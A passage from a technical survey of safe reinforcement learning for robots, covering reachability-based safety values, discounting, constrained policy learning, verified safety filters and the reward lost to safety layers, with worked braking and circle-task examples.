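The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. The first term is a least-squares estimate based on features $\phi$ of the state and action. The second is a deduction for uncertainty, which is large where data are scarce. The program removes states with $\tilde p_0 < 1 - \epsilon$ from the candidate set and repeats the calculation until the set no longer changes.

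With this deduction, a gap in the data shrinks the safe set only in that region. In BRSL, the largest gap anywhere determines $\delta$ and enlarges every reachable set. However, Hashimoto and colleagues' method needs features that are known in advance and describe the robot's transition probabilities exactly. It also requires a finite list of actions and an initial safe set. For continuous states, it uses a grid and a Lipschitz constant for the features, so it still depends on a smoothness assumption.

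Hashimoto and colleagues handle the changing policy by separating two kinds of data. The learning robot collects *grow* data, which the program uses to propose a larger safe set. A fixed procedure then collects *certification* data from fresh starts, which the program uses only to test the proposed set. If the set passes, it replaces the old one; otherwise the old one stays. Without this separation, the program could choose a set that looks safe only because of chance patterns in the data, and then confirm it with the same data.

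Each update therefore requires a new set of runs that the robot cannot use for learning, and the theorem needs independent data for each of the $N$ backward steps. The confidence level also applies to each update separately. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe set, the union bound on accepting at least one over 20 updates is 100%, which is no guarantee. To get 95% confidence over all 20 from this bound, each test would need 99.75% confidence.

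## Learning from experience which states can still be saved

With black-box dynamics, nobody can calculate the braking robot's stopping distance of $v^2/2$ in advance. But the robot can learn from its own runs which states are still safe, using much the same algorithms it would use to maximize reward. They only have to score each run by its smallest safety margin instead of its total reward.

### The safety Bellman equation

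The *safety margin* $g(s)$, which *CrossSafe* calls $h$, is negative in the unsafe set and zero or positive everywhere else. For the braking robot, it is again the gap to the wall. (Several papers reverse the sign.)

The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin on the safest possible path, and that smallest margin occurs either now or later. If it occurs now, it is $g(s)$. If it occurs later, it is the safety value of the next state $s'$, and the robot can choose the action that makes this value as large as possible. Therefore

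$$V(s) = \min\bigl\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\bigr\}$$

Suppose the braking robot is 3 meters from the wall at 2 m/s. If it brakes for one 0.1-second step, it ends up 2.805 meters away at 1.9 m/s, and the next value is 2.805 − 1.805 = 1. If it keeps its speed, the next value is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8. Braking gives the higher next value, 1, which is less than the current margin of 3, so the current value is 1.

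A program can solve the equation by starting with $V = g$ and repeatedly updating the value of every state. After $k$ rounds, the value is the smallest margin within the next $k$ steps. For a robot 1 meter from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the value starts at 1 and turns negative in the sixth round, because the robot hits the wall during the sixth step even if it brakes fully.

In control engineering, the continuous-time version is called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. It treats the noise as an opponent that always picks the worst disturbance:

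$$V(s) = \min\bigl\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_{w \in W} V(f(s,a) + w) \,\bigr\}$$

When the robot's equations of motion are known, a program can use a grid to compute which states can still be saved. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

Learning replaces the grid with a neural network and the equations with recorded steps. The network usually estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, the smallest margin if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Each update needs only $s$, $a$, $g(s)$ and $s'$, which are all in a recorded step. However, the recorded steps contain typical noise, and the learner averages over it. Learning the worst case also requires an opponent that chooses the disturbances, which is practical mainly in a simulator.

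The minimum in the equation separates safe runs from unsafe ones, which a sum can fail to do. Suppose one robot drives past a shelf at a distance of 10 centimeters for 100 steps, and another stays far from everything except for three steps in which it bumps into a rack. If every step within 20 centimeters of an obstacle has a cost of 1, the total is 100 for the first robot and 3 for the second. The smallest margin is positive for the first and negative for the second. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about cars, which must keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average.

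### Why learning needs a discount

The safety Bellman equation has too many solutions. Suppose a robot is at rest 3 meters from the wall and its best action is to stay there. The next state is then the same as the current one, so the equation becomes $V = \min\{3, V\}$, which holds for any value up to 3. A network that predicts −10 for every state also satisfies the equation, as long as no margin is below −10. Training could therefore settle on a value function that marks every state as unsafe.

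Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\bigr\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends immediately, and the current margin is the final score. For the robot at rest, the only solution is now $V = 3$. In general, each update shrinks the distance between any two candidate functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. Such an update is a *contraction*. It has exactly one solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting point.

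Fisac and colleagues compared the results of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, three times as many as grid-based methods can usually handle.

Discounting also moves the boundary of the safe set. For a braking robot whose margin shrinks until it stops, the discounted value is a weighted average of all the margins along the way, so it is higher than the smallest margin. States from which a collision is inevitable can therefore look safe. The table shows this effect at 2 m/s, where the true stopping distance is 2 meters.

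| Discount factor | Gap at which the value reaches zero | Impact speed with full braking from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.99 | 1.86 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.999 | 1.99 m | 0.2 m/s |

These numbers depend on the margin continuing to fall after the robot passes the wall. A real robot stops at the wall, so the designer has to give collisions a clearly negative margin. If the margin at impact were only −0.02 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the robot 1 meter from the wall would have a discounted value of about +0.01, even though it cannot avoid the crash.

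The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ toward 1 during training. This improves accuracy but weakens the contraction, which makes learning less stable. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this way of inserting the discount ad hoc.

### Discounts that leave the boundary in place

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each future margin instead of averaging it with the current one. They work in continuous time and with the goal of reaching a set, but for avoiding failure in discrete steps the equation becomes

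$$V(s) = \min\bigl\{\, g(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s') \,\bigr\}$$

The value is the smallest of the discounted margins $\gamma^t g(s_t)$. Discounting multiplies each margin by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so a state has a negative value exactly when failure is inevitable. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction, and in their numerical experiments the boundary agreed with the Hamilton-Jacobi solution.

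The sign of the value can still be hard to learn. Without a time limit, the discounted margins of a robot that stays safe shrink toward zero, so no safe state has a value above zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 1,000 steps from a crash with a margin of −1 has a value of about −0.00004, which a neural network cannot reliably tell apart from zero. With a time limit, safe states keep a positive value.

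*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the discounting by looking further ahead. Its learner picks a random number of steps $n$, takes the smallest margin recorded over those steps, and includes the network's estimate for the state that follows only with probability $\delta^n$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, it looks 100 steps ahead on average. The update is a contraction as long as $\delta$ is below 1, and the result approaches the undiscounted value as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so a designer can improve accuracy without giving up stability. A single update also carries warnings back many steps.

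In tests with a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on hardware, this method located the boundary and estimated the margins more accurately than one-step updates. The learned value served as a monitor that turned a headlight red when it predicted that the robot could no longer recover. The monitor evaluates only one fixed policy, so another policy might still save the robot when the light is red.

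### The value as a filter

A filter based on the learned value accepts an action if $Q(s,a) \ge 0$. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value. At 2 m/s, keeping the speed for one more step has the value $d - 2.2$, so the filter makes the robot brake as soon as the gap is less than 2.2 meters, as the failsafe check does. But this filter doesn't need a maneuver specified in advance, so it can also learn to swerve around a small obstacle. Oh and colleagues prove that, with an exact value, the filter would not reduce the best reward that a safe policy can earn.

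Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such filters act only near the boundary. If the task policy does not account for safety and keeps steering the robot toward the boundary, control switches back and forth and the robot jitters. One way to avoid this is to train the task policy with the safety value as a constraint.

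### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

A robot that always takes the safest action drives away from the wall and stays away. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate the safety value of the current policy $\pi$ instead of the safest one:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\; V^\pi(s') \,\}$$

The policy then maximizes the return, subject to $V^\pi(s) \ge 0$ for every starting state from which some policy can stay safe. The robot may go arbitrarily close to the wall, provided it can stop in time and does.

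This gives one constraint per starting state instead of a single budget, so the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ also depends on the state, and a neural network computes it. With $V_r^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from $s$, the training problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\, V^\pi(s) \,\bigr]$$

The multiplier rises wherever the safety value is negative. In an inevitable collision state it keeps rising, because no policy can satisfy the constraint there, so the designer has to cap it. In such states the reward has little effect on the policy, which is trained mainly to keep the violation small. Yu and colleagues prove that the method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), converges to a locally optimal policy in problems with finitely many states and actions.

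Their first test in 2022 was essentially the braking robot with a wall on either side and an acceleration limit of 0.5. The learned safe set closely matched the numerical solution.

In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. It could earn more reward by leaving the range. Over five runs, RCRL learned a policy that followed the circle accurately wherever this was allowed and had no violations. A fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method with a cost budget both earned higher returns, but with many violations. A policy trained with a control barrier function, a hand-designed safety condition that also depends on speed, stayed in the range but only flew back and forth horizontally. This was because the condition classified every state with vertical motion as unsafe in the slices of the state space that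 Yu and colleagues examined.

RCRL also had the lowest violation rates on three Safety Gym tasks in which the robot saw its surroundings only through sensors such as lidar. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the other constrained methods. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set.

### Starting outside the safe set

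Suppose a robot starts half a meter inside a restricted area, where it does no damage but is not supposed to be. Its smallest margin is already −0.5, and that value stays the same whether the robot leaves immediately or remains there forever. RCRL therefore gives the robot no incentive to leave. This also slows learning in general, because improving any moment other than the worst one does not change the value.

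Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise both points, and add that RCRL assumes motion without randomness. Their own method, RESPO, learns the probability $\phi$ that the robot will ever enter the unsafe set $F$:

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\bigl\{\, \mathbf{1}[s \in F],\; \mathbb{E}[\phi^\pi(s')] \,\bigr\}$$

The first term is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. RESPO needs this probability for the safest policy, and uses a learned estimate $p(s)$ to decide what the robot should care about:

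$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, (1-p(s))\,(V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s)) - p(s)\, V_c^\pi(s) \,\bigr]$$

$V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of costs. Where $p$ is near 0, the policy maximizes reward with a cost budget of zero. Where $p$ is near 1, it ignores reward and only reduces the total cost. The robot in the restricted area then leaves, because every additional step there adds to the total. The sum also works in the safe region, since a sum of nonnegative costs is zero only if no violation ever occurs.

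The estimate $p$ also needs a discount to converge, which makes distant failures look unlikely even when they are certain.

In 2023, Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks. It generally earned the highest reward among the methods with safety constraints, with few or no violations. When another of these methods earned more than RESPO, it also had several times as many violations. For example, RCRL earned slightly more on the PointButton task but violated the constraint over three times as often.

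In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. They were supposed to stay at least 0.5 meters apart and, if possible, within 0.8 meters of each other. Only the RESPO drones avoided the wall, and they usually kept their distance. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero earned almost no reward on the benchmark tasks, which suggests that the estimate $p$ makes a zero budget workable.

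The method is sensitive to its learning rates, though. The estimate $p$ has to change more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier, and the reward fell when Ganai and colleagues made it change faster or slower. In the 2026 tests of ReCORS, RESPO's drones stayed almost in place, so its balance of reward and safety does not carry over to every task.

Newer methods build the safety value into the reward or the return. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) subtracts a penalty that grows as the next violation gets closer. This method had substantially fewer violations than the other methods on several of the ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, but it still uses a cost budget of 25 per episode.

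Rao and colleagues cap the expected return at the policy's safety value, so the policy gains nothing from a high return in a dangerous state. The designer has to scale the margins to match the rewards, because a margin of 1 meter would otherwise cap a return of 50 at 1. In simulations with worst-case disturbances, the trained policies had almost no violations.

### Checking a boundary learned by a network

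Even if the equation is exact, the network trained to solve it can be wrong. A small error deep inside the safe set is harmless, but near the boundary it can turn a negative value positive and make an unsafe state look safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, where networks classified parts of the hazards themselves as safe after ordinary training.

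They prove that a learned $Q$ is a valid filter if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever $Q(s,a) \ge 0$, the current margin $g(s)$ is not negative.
2. Wherever $Q(s,a) \ge 0$, some action $a'$ in the next state also has $Q(s',a') \ge 0$.

The first condition rules out a failure now, and the second means that the filter can always find another acceptable action. The filter does not need the true safety value, so the network's estimate may be wrong as long as it is consistent.

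To check the conditions, a solver searches for a state and action that violate them. The network trains on any counterexamples it finds, and the search starts again. With an ordinary network, this process shrank the safe set to nothing. Li and colleagues therefore use a *multiplicative* network, which multiplies the outputs of two smaller networks, one that takes the state as input and one that takes both the state and the action. This suits the problem because the effect of an action on the safety value is roughly the action multiplied by a factor that depends on the state.

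On four simulated tasks, including a wheeled robot and a robot arm, the verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69 on the study's scale, while the ordinary network's verified set had size zero on all four. But these networks had only 32 neurons per layer and three to six inputs. The solver also needs the equations of motion, because the second condition contains the next state $s'$. The finished filter runs without these equations, but for black-box dynamics the proof first requires a model with guaranteed error bounds.

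In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the filter easier to analyze. Their filter solves a quadratic program whose parameters are learned through reinforcement learning, and this structure makes it possible to certify formally that the system remains safe over time.

A weaker guarantee requires no solver. The safety value can never exceed the current margin, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) writes it as the margin minus a nonnegative correction and trains a network to predict only the correction. For the braking robot, the correction is $v^2/2$. However wrong the network is, the filter never classifies a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, but it can misjudge the stopping distance.

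When the dynamics are a black box, an engineer can test the learned set statistically by starting the robot from states drawn at random from the set and having it take the highest-valued action at every step. If none of 2,995 independent runs fails, then at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe, with 95% confidence. The figure of 2,995 comes from the formula for the minimum number of conformal calibration runs.

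This test can understate the risk because the robot does not visit states at random. If the unsafe 0.1% forms a thin strip along the boundary, random test states rarely fall into it, but a policy that keeps pushing toward the wall may reach it in every episode. It is better to draw the test states from those where the filter intervenes during the actual task.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) relies less on the network. It treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" whose proposals a supervisor must check. The supervisor could, for example, use BRSL's reachable sets, and the learned policy could supply a better fallback than braking.

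### Learning from failures that have already happened

To learn where failure becomes inevitable, the network needs examples of failure. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good estimates require many samples, which conflicts with safety when a robot has only a limited number of attempts. Training a network on new data can also make it less accurate on what it learned earlier.

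A designer can make some failures harmless by moving the unsafe set away from the real hazard. Suppose the robot practices with a line painted 3 meters in front of a wall. If it crosses the line at 2 m/s, it can stop before the wall even if it brakes at only 0.7 m/s². If the robot moves the same way everywhere, the value it learns for the line also applies to the wall.

Offline methods learn from existing recordings instead. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a sequence of shrinking sets. The first set, $K_0$, contains all states that are not failures. Each following set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous one:

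$$K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \,\}$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for at least $k$ steps. The robot 1 meter from the wall at 2 m/s is in $K_5$ but not in $K_6$. Under mild conditions, the sets converge to the maximal safe set as $k$ grows. The learner only has to predict whether a state belongs to a set, so the labels are always 0 or 1 and do not shrink with distance as discounted values do.

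For each set, the algorithm trains a network on the recorded steps. A step is a positive example if it contains no violation and ends in the previous set. A state stays in the set if its estimated share of positive examples is above a threshold, because a state needs only one good action to belong there. A state that the network wrongly removes can never return, and its removal lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it. To limit such errors, the algorithm keeps every recorded state that was followed by $k$ safe steps.

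Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with a numerical solution for a simple car, then tested the method on 17 benchmark tasks in robotics and driving. It met the average cost limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Because these results are averages, individual runs can still fail.

The recordings limit what the method can learn. If the recorded drivers never braked harder than 0.5 m/s², a robot at 2 m/s will seem to need 4 meters to stop. This makes the set too small but not unsafe. Having no recorded failures is worse, because every example is then positive and the set never shrinks. The method therefore needs some failures, which can come from old logs or a simulator. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses recordings with few violations by using a model to generate additional cost signals.

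### Filters that learn from camera images

Nobody can write down a margin for some failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers a robot arm that must lift an open bag of candy without spilling any. People labeled camera images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned to recognize them. The method then learned the safety value from motion predicted by a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers (the *latent state*) and predicts how these change. On a real Franka arm, the same filter guarded against failures by a human operator and two learned policies.

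Such a filter is only as reliable as the world model's predictions of the robot's motion. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained without recordings of a robot entering the unsafe region. When used to predict that motion, the model wrongly predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses conformal prediction to detect the world model's prediction errors during operation. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image, and builds an uncertainty set from the recent errors. It then acts on the lowest safety value in this set, so it intervenes if the predicted state has a value of 0.3 but another state in the set has −0.1. The filter becomes more cautious when the world model performs badly, but only after it has observed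 an error.

Compression can also make a filter too cautious. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, and a filter that rarely accepts unsafe states will reject both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of adding safety labels. With a separate network trained only on these labels, the filter confused safe and unsafe states least, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

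### Tests on real robots

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a robot hand with 16 joints that had to move an object into a series of positions without dropping it. The margin is 0.3 meters minus the object's distance from the hand. Their filter uses a second network, trained in simulation, to add a correction to each action, rather than comparing a safety value with zero. An adjustable weight sets the strength of the correction.

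The evaluation took 13.3 hours and covered 4,800 goals with four objects and six wrist orientations. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. If each of the four combinations of policy and filter had 1,200 goals, the drop rate per goal fell from 1.3% to 0.3% with motion capture and from 7.3% to 3.8% with the wrist camera, which is still about one drop every 26 goals.

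Derajić tested learned safety functions on ground and flying robots navigating around obstacles, both in simulation and on hardware. The robots avoided collisions better with these functions than with geometric or hand-designed methods, especially when the planner looked only a short way ahead or the obstacles moved. However, the networks learned from safety values computed with known robot models. The experiments therefore support learned safety values as fast approximations but provide little evidence about learning them by trial and error with black-box dynamics.

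## When the highest reward lies beside an unsafe region

A safety layer reduces reward only slightly when the best route stays far from every obstacle. The loss can be much larger when the reward keeps rising up to the edge of the unsafe set, because the actions a cautious layer rejects there are often the ones with the highest reward.

A protected robot can earn less than the best unsafe policy for three reasons, which add up to the total shortfall:

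$$J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{learned}} = (J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{safe}}) + (J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{layer}}) + (J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{learned}})$$

Here $J_{\text{free}}$ is the best return without any safety rule, $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return of a policy that never fails, $J_{\text{layer}}$ is the best return the layer permits, and $J_{\text{learned}}$ is the return the robot achieves after training.

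The first difference is the *constraint loss*, the reward that only unsafe policies can earn. The second is the *conservatism loss*, which a more accurate safety layer would reduce. The third is the *learning loss*, which arises when training does not find the best policy that the layer permits.

A learner without a safety layer also has a learning loss, which may be larger. In the 2018 tests by Dalal and colleagues, the spaceship learned to reach its target only with a layer. Although a layer only removes options, a protected robot can still outscore an unprotected one, as BRSL did on the point mass. Comparing final scores therefore does not show how large each loss is.

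### The circle task

Achiam and colleagues introduced a task in 2017 in which the reward pulls the robot toward the unsafe set at almost every step. The robot earns reward for driving quickly around a circle that lies partly in a forbidden area. With position $(x, y)$, velocity $v$ and target radius $R$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{v \cdot (-y,\, x)}{1 + \bigl|\, \lVert (x,y) \rVert - R \,\bigr|}$$

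The numerator is the robot's speed around the center multiplied by its distance from the center. The denominator is 1 on the target circle and grows by 1 for every meter away from it.

In the original version, the robot has to stay in a strip around the line $x = 0$. For the point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to each side, so the best permitted path runs along the two edges of the strip for most of its length. Wagener and colleagues kept the strip for SAILR but reduced the radius to 5.

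Selim and colleagues chose a task to find out how conservative BRSL is. The robot is safe only inside a box that fits entirely within the target circle, so it can never reach the circle safely. *LOCU* (2026) still uses the task, with versions for a ball, a car and a drone.

### A worked example

The dimensions in this example are invented, but the robot's top speed of 2 m/s and maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² in any direction match those of Selim and colleagues' point mass. The target circle has a radius of 10 meters. Each side of the box is 7 meters from the circle's center, so the corners are 9.9 meters from the center, just inside the circle.

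A robot that drives at speed $v$ on a circle of radius $\rho$ inside the target earns $v\rho / (11 - \rho)$ per step. The table gives the reward for several paths at a constant 2 m/s.

| Path | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Target circle, radius 10 m (outside the box) | 20 |
| Square with rounded corners along the walls | about 4.5 |
| Circle of radius 7 m, touching each wall | 3.5 |
| Circle of radius 6.71 m, straight-line braking always possible | 3.13 |
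| Circle of radius 6 m, 1 m from each wall | 2.4 |

If the robot is limited to circular paths, the constraint loss is 16.5 per step, the difference in reward between the target circle and the largest circle inside the box. The robot earns about 4.5, more than on any safe circle, if it follows the walls and rounds each corner with a radius of 4 meters, its tightest turn at 2 m/s, because this path gets closer to the target circle in the corners. The other calculations use circles for simplicity.

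If the layer keeps the robot 1 meter from every wall, the largest permitted circle has a radius of 6 meters, and the reward falls from 3.5 to 2.4, a drop of 31%. The whole drop is conservatism loss, because the robot could have driven the larger circle safely.

A layer can instead require that the robot always be able to brake to a stop in a straight line inside the box. From 2 m/s, the robot needs 2 meters to stop. It would leave the circle along a tangent, so by Pythagoras' theorem it would stop $\sqrt{\rho^2 + 2^2}$ meters from the center. The possible stopping points form a larger circle that must fit inside the box, so this distance must not exceed 7 meters. The radius can be at most $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.71 meters, and the reward is 3.13, which is 11% lower than on the 7-meter circle.

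Yet a robot that kept turning would never have left the box. The 7-meter circle requires a sideways acceleration of $2^2/7$, or 0.57 m/s², which is well within the limit. The robot could also meet the requirement to stop inside the box from any point on this circle, by reducing its speed toward the wall faster than its speed along it. The layer loses reward because it checks only one way to stop.

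Driving more slowly does not help. At 1 m/s the stopping distance is only half a meter, so the robot could use a radius of 6.98 meters, but it would earn a reward of only 1.74. *LOCU* notes that a speed limit lowers the achievable return in this task because the reward is proportional to the speed around the circle.

Noise reduces the reward further. With shifts of up to 1 centimeter per step, a 20-step stop needs a margin of 20 centimeters, as in the braking example, so the largest circle has a radius of 6.50 meters and earns 2.89. Some margin is unavoidable, but most of the 20 centimeters comes from predicting the motion as if the robot could not react. A robot that measures its position at every step can correct a shift before many more accumulate.

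The relative size of these losses depends on the reward formula. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium's version, which also divides the reward by the robot's distance from the center, so a larger radius no longer earns more by itself. In the example, the 7-meter circle would earn 0.5 and the 6-meter circle 0.4, so the 1-meter margin would reduce the reward by 20% instead of 31%.

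An engineer who knows the dynamics of a test system can measure the conservatism loss separately from the learning loss. The engineer designs a good safe controller by hand, such as one that follows the 7-meter circle, and records its reward with and without the layer. Nothing is learned in this test, so any drop in reward comes from the layer's corrections. The drop may overstate the conservatism loss, because a controller designed for the layer could earn more reward with it.

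### How much reward SAILR can lose

In SAILR, a backup policy takes over when the learner's action looks too dangerous. Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this costs:

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \frac{2\,P(\pi^*)}{1-\gamma} - \varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy without the layer, and $\pi^*$ is any comparison policy, usually the best one. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the layer would interrupt $\pi^*$, with early interruptions weighted more heavily. As in the safety half of the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is the learned policy's shortfall in the surrogate problem, where an interruption ends the episode with a penalty of 1. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$.

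The proof has three steps:

1. An interruption costs $\pi^*$ at most the penalty of 1 and all later reward, which is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its return in the surrogate problem is therefore lower than its real return by at most $P(\pi^*)$ times the sum of these two amounts.
2. In the surrogate problem, the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, so it falls short of the return of $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$.
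3. The learned policy's real return is at least as high as its surrogate return, because the surrogate problem only takes reward away.

Wagener and colleagues then round $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$ up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ to simplify the formula. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this replaces a factor of 101 with 200. Since the return cannot exceed 100, the published bound gives no information when the layer would interrupt the best policy with a probability above one half.

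That happens quickly in the circle example. Suppose the robot starts on the 7-meter circle at a point where it touches a wall, and the layer intervenes as soon as the robot could no longer brake in a straight line. The layer then intervenes after about 3.5 seconds. The weighted probability is about 0.7, and the bound allows a loss of 140, although the most the robot could lose is 100. The actual difference in reward between the 7-meter and 6.71-meter circles is 11%.

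The bound is more useful when the comparison policy follows the 6.71-meter circle, where the layer never interrupts the robot. $P$ is then zero, so the learned policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than that policy. In general, SAILR's learned policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy that the layer would never interrupt. The difference in reward between the two circles is the conservatism loss, and $\varepsilon$ limits the learning loss.

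### A perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy with a safety filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Their theorem applies to a *perfect* filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe in a given state if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set.

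The proof compares two problems. In one, the learner may propose any action $a$, and the filter $\phi$ turns it into $\phi(s,a)$. In the other, the learner may choose only from the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The best returns satisfy

$$\max_{a \in A}\bigl[\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \,\bigr] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \,\bigr]$$

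The two sides are equal because the filter passes every safe action the learner proposes and never outputs an unsafe one. Both problems therefore have the same Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best returns are the same. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays in place.

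Under the theorem, the filter can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, even full braking, because the best policy never needs a correction. The choice of replacement can still affect how fast the robot learns.

The theorem assumes that the robot starts in the maximal safe set, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. It also requires a perfect filter that remains attached after training. The result is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes the policy that training approaches in the long run, not how long this takes. Oh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee carries over to the filtered problem if the algorithm's own conditions still hold there, but neural network training usually has no such guarantee.

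### Tests on Goal and Circle

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per method. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed position past four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle inside four walls. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall counts as a violation.

Two filters use a fallback policy and its safety value, both learned beforehand. The *value-based* filter accepts or rejects an action according to the learned safety value. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. The task policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The baselines were constrained policy optimization and SAC without a filter, whose episodes ended at the first violation.

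Only the rollout-based filter prevented all violations, because its check includes a stop. On the Goal task, all methods eventually reached about the same return, though constrained policy optimization took much longer. On the Circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from wasting experience on attempts that hit the wall.

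These results support the claim that a good filter need not slow learning, but they are a weak test of whether conservatism loss is zero. The filtered learner was compared only with other learners, and nobody calculated the return of the best safe policy. If the rollout-based filter ruled out the best 10% of the achievable return and the unfiltered learner ended 20% below the best safe policy, the filtered policy could still have earned the higher return.

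The Circle task was easier in one respect than the versions by Achiam and by Selim and colleagues. The target circle lay inside the walls, so the car could reach the highest reward safely, although high speed still made it more likely to hit a wall.

The count of zero violations covers only task-policy training. Learning the fallback policy and its safety value took 2 million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 steps for the Goal policy and 150,000 for the Circle policy. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks if the dynamics and the unsafe set stay the same. Without a simulator, however, those 2 million steps would be the dangerous part of training a physical robot.

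### Why the two theorems agree

SAILR's bound allows a large loss, but it is consistent with the theorem by Oh and colleagues that perfect filters cause none. Wagener and colleagues identify a special case in which the bound's loss term, $P(\pi^*)$, is zero, which gives the same conclusion as the theorem. In this case, the best policy never fails, and the layer never interrupts it because the layer intervenes only when an action raises the failure probability above the lowest achievable level.

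The results differ when the comparison policy carries some risk. With a budget of 0.005 crashes per run, the warehouse robot earned 8.95 points by taking the risky short route half of the time, while the route without crashes earned 8. A layer that permits no added risk would interrupt the first policy in half of its runs, and SAILR's bound includes the resulting loss. Oh and colleagues compare only with policies that never fail, so their theorem leaves out the 0.95-point difference, a constraint loss that even a perfect filter would incur.

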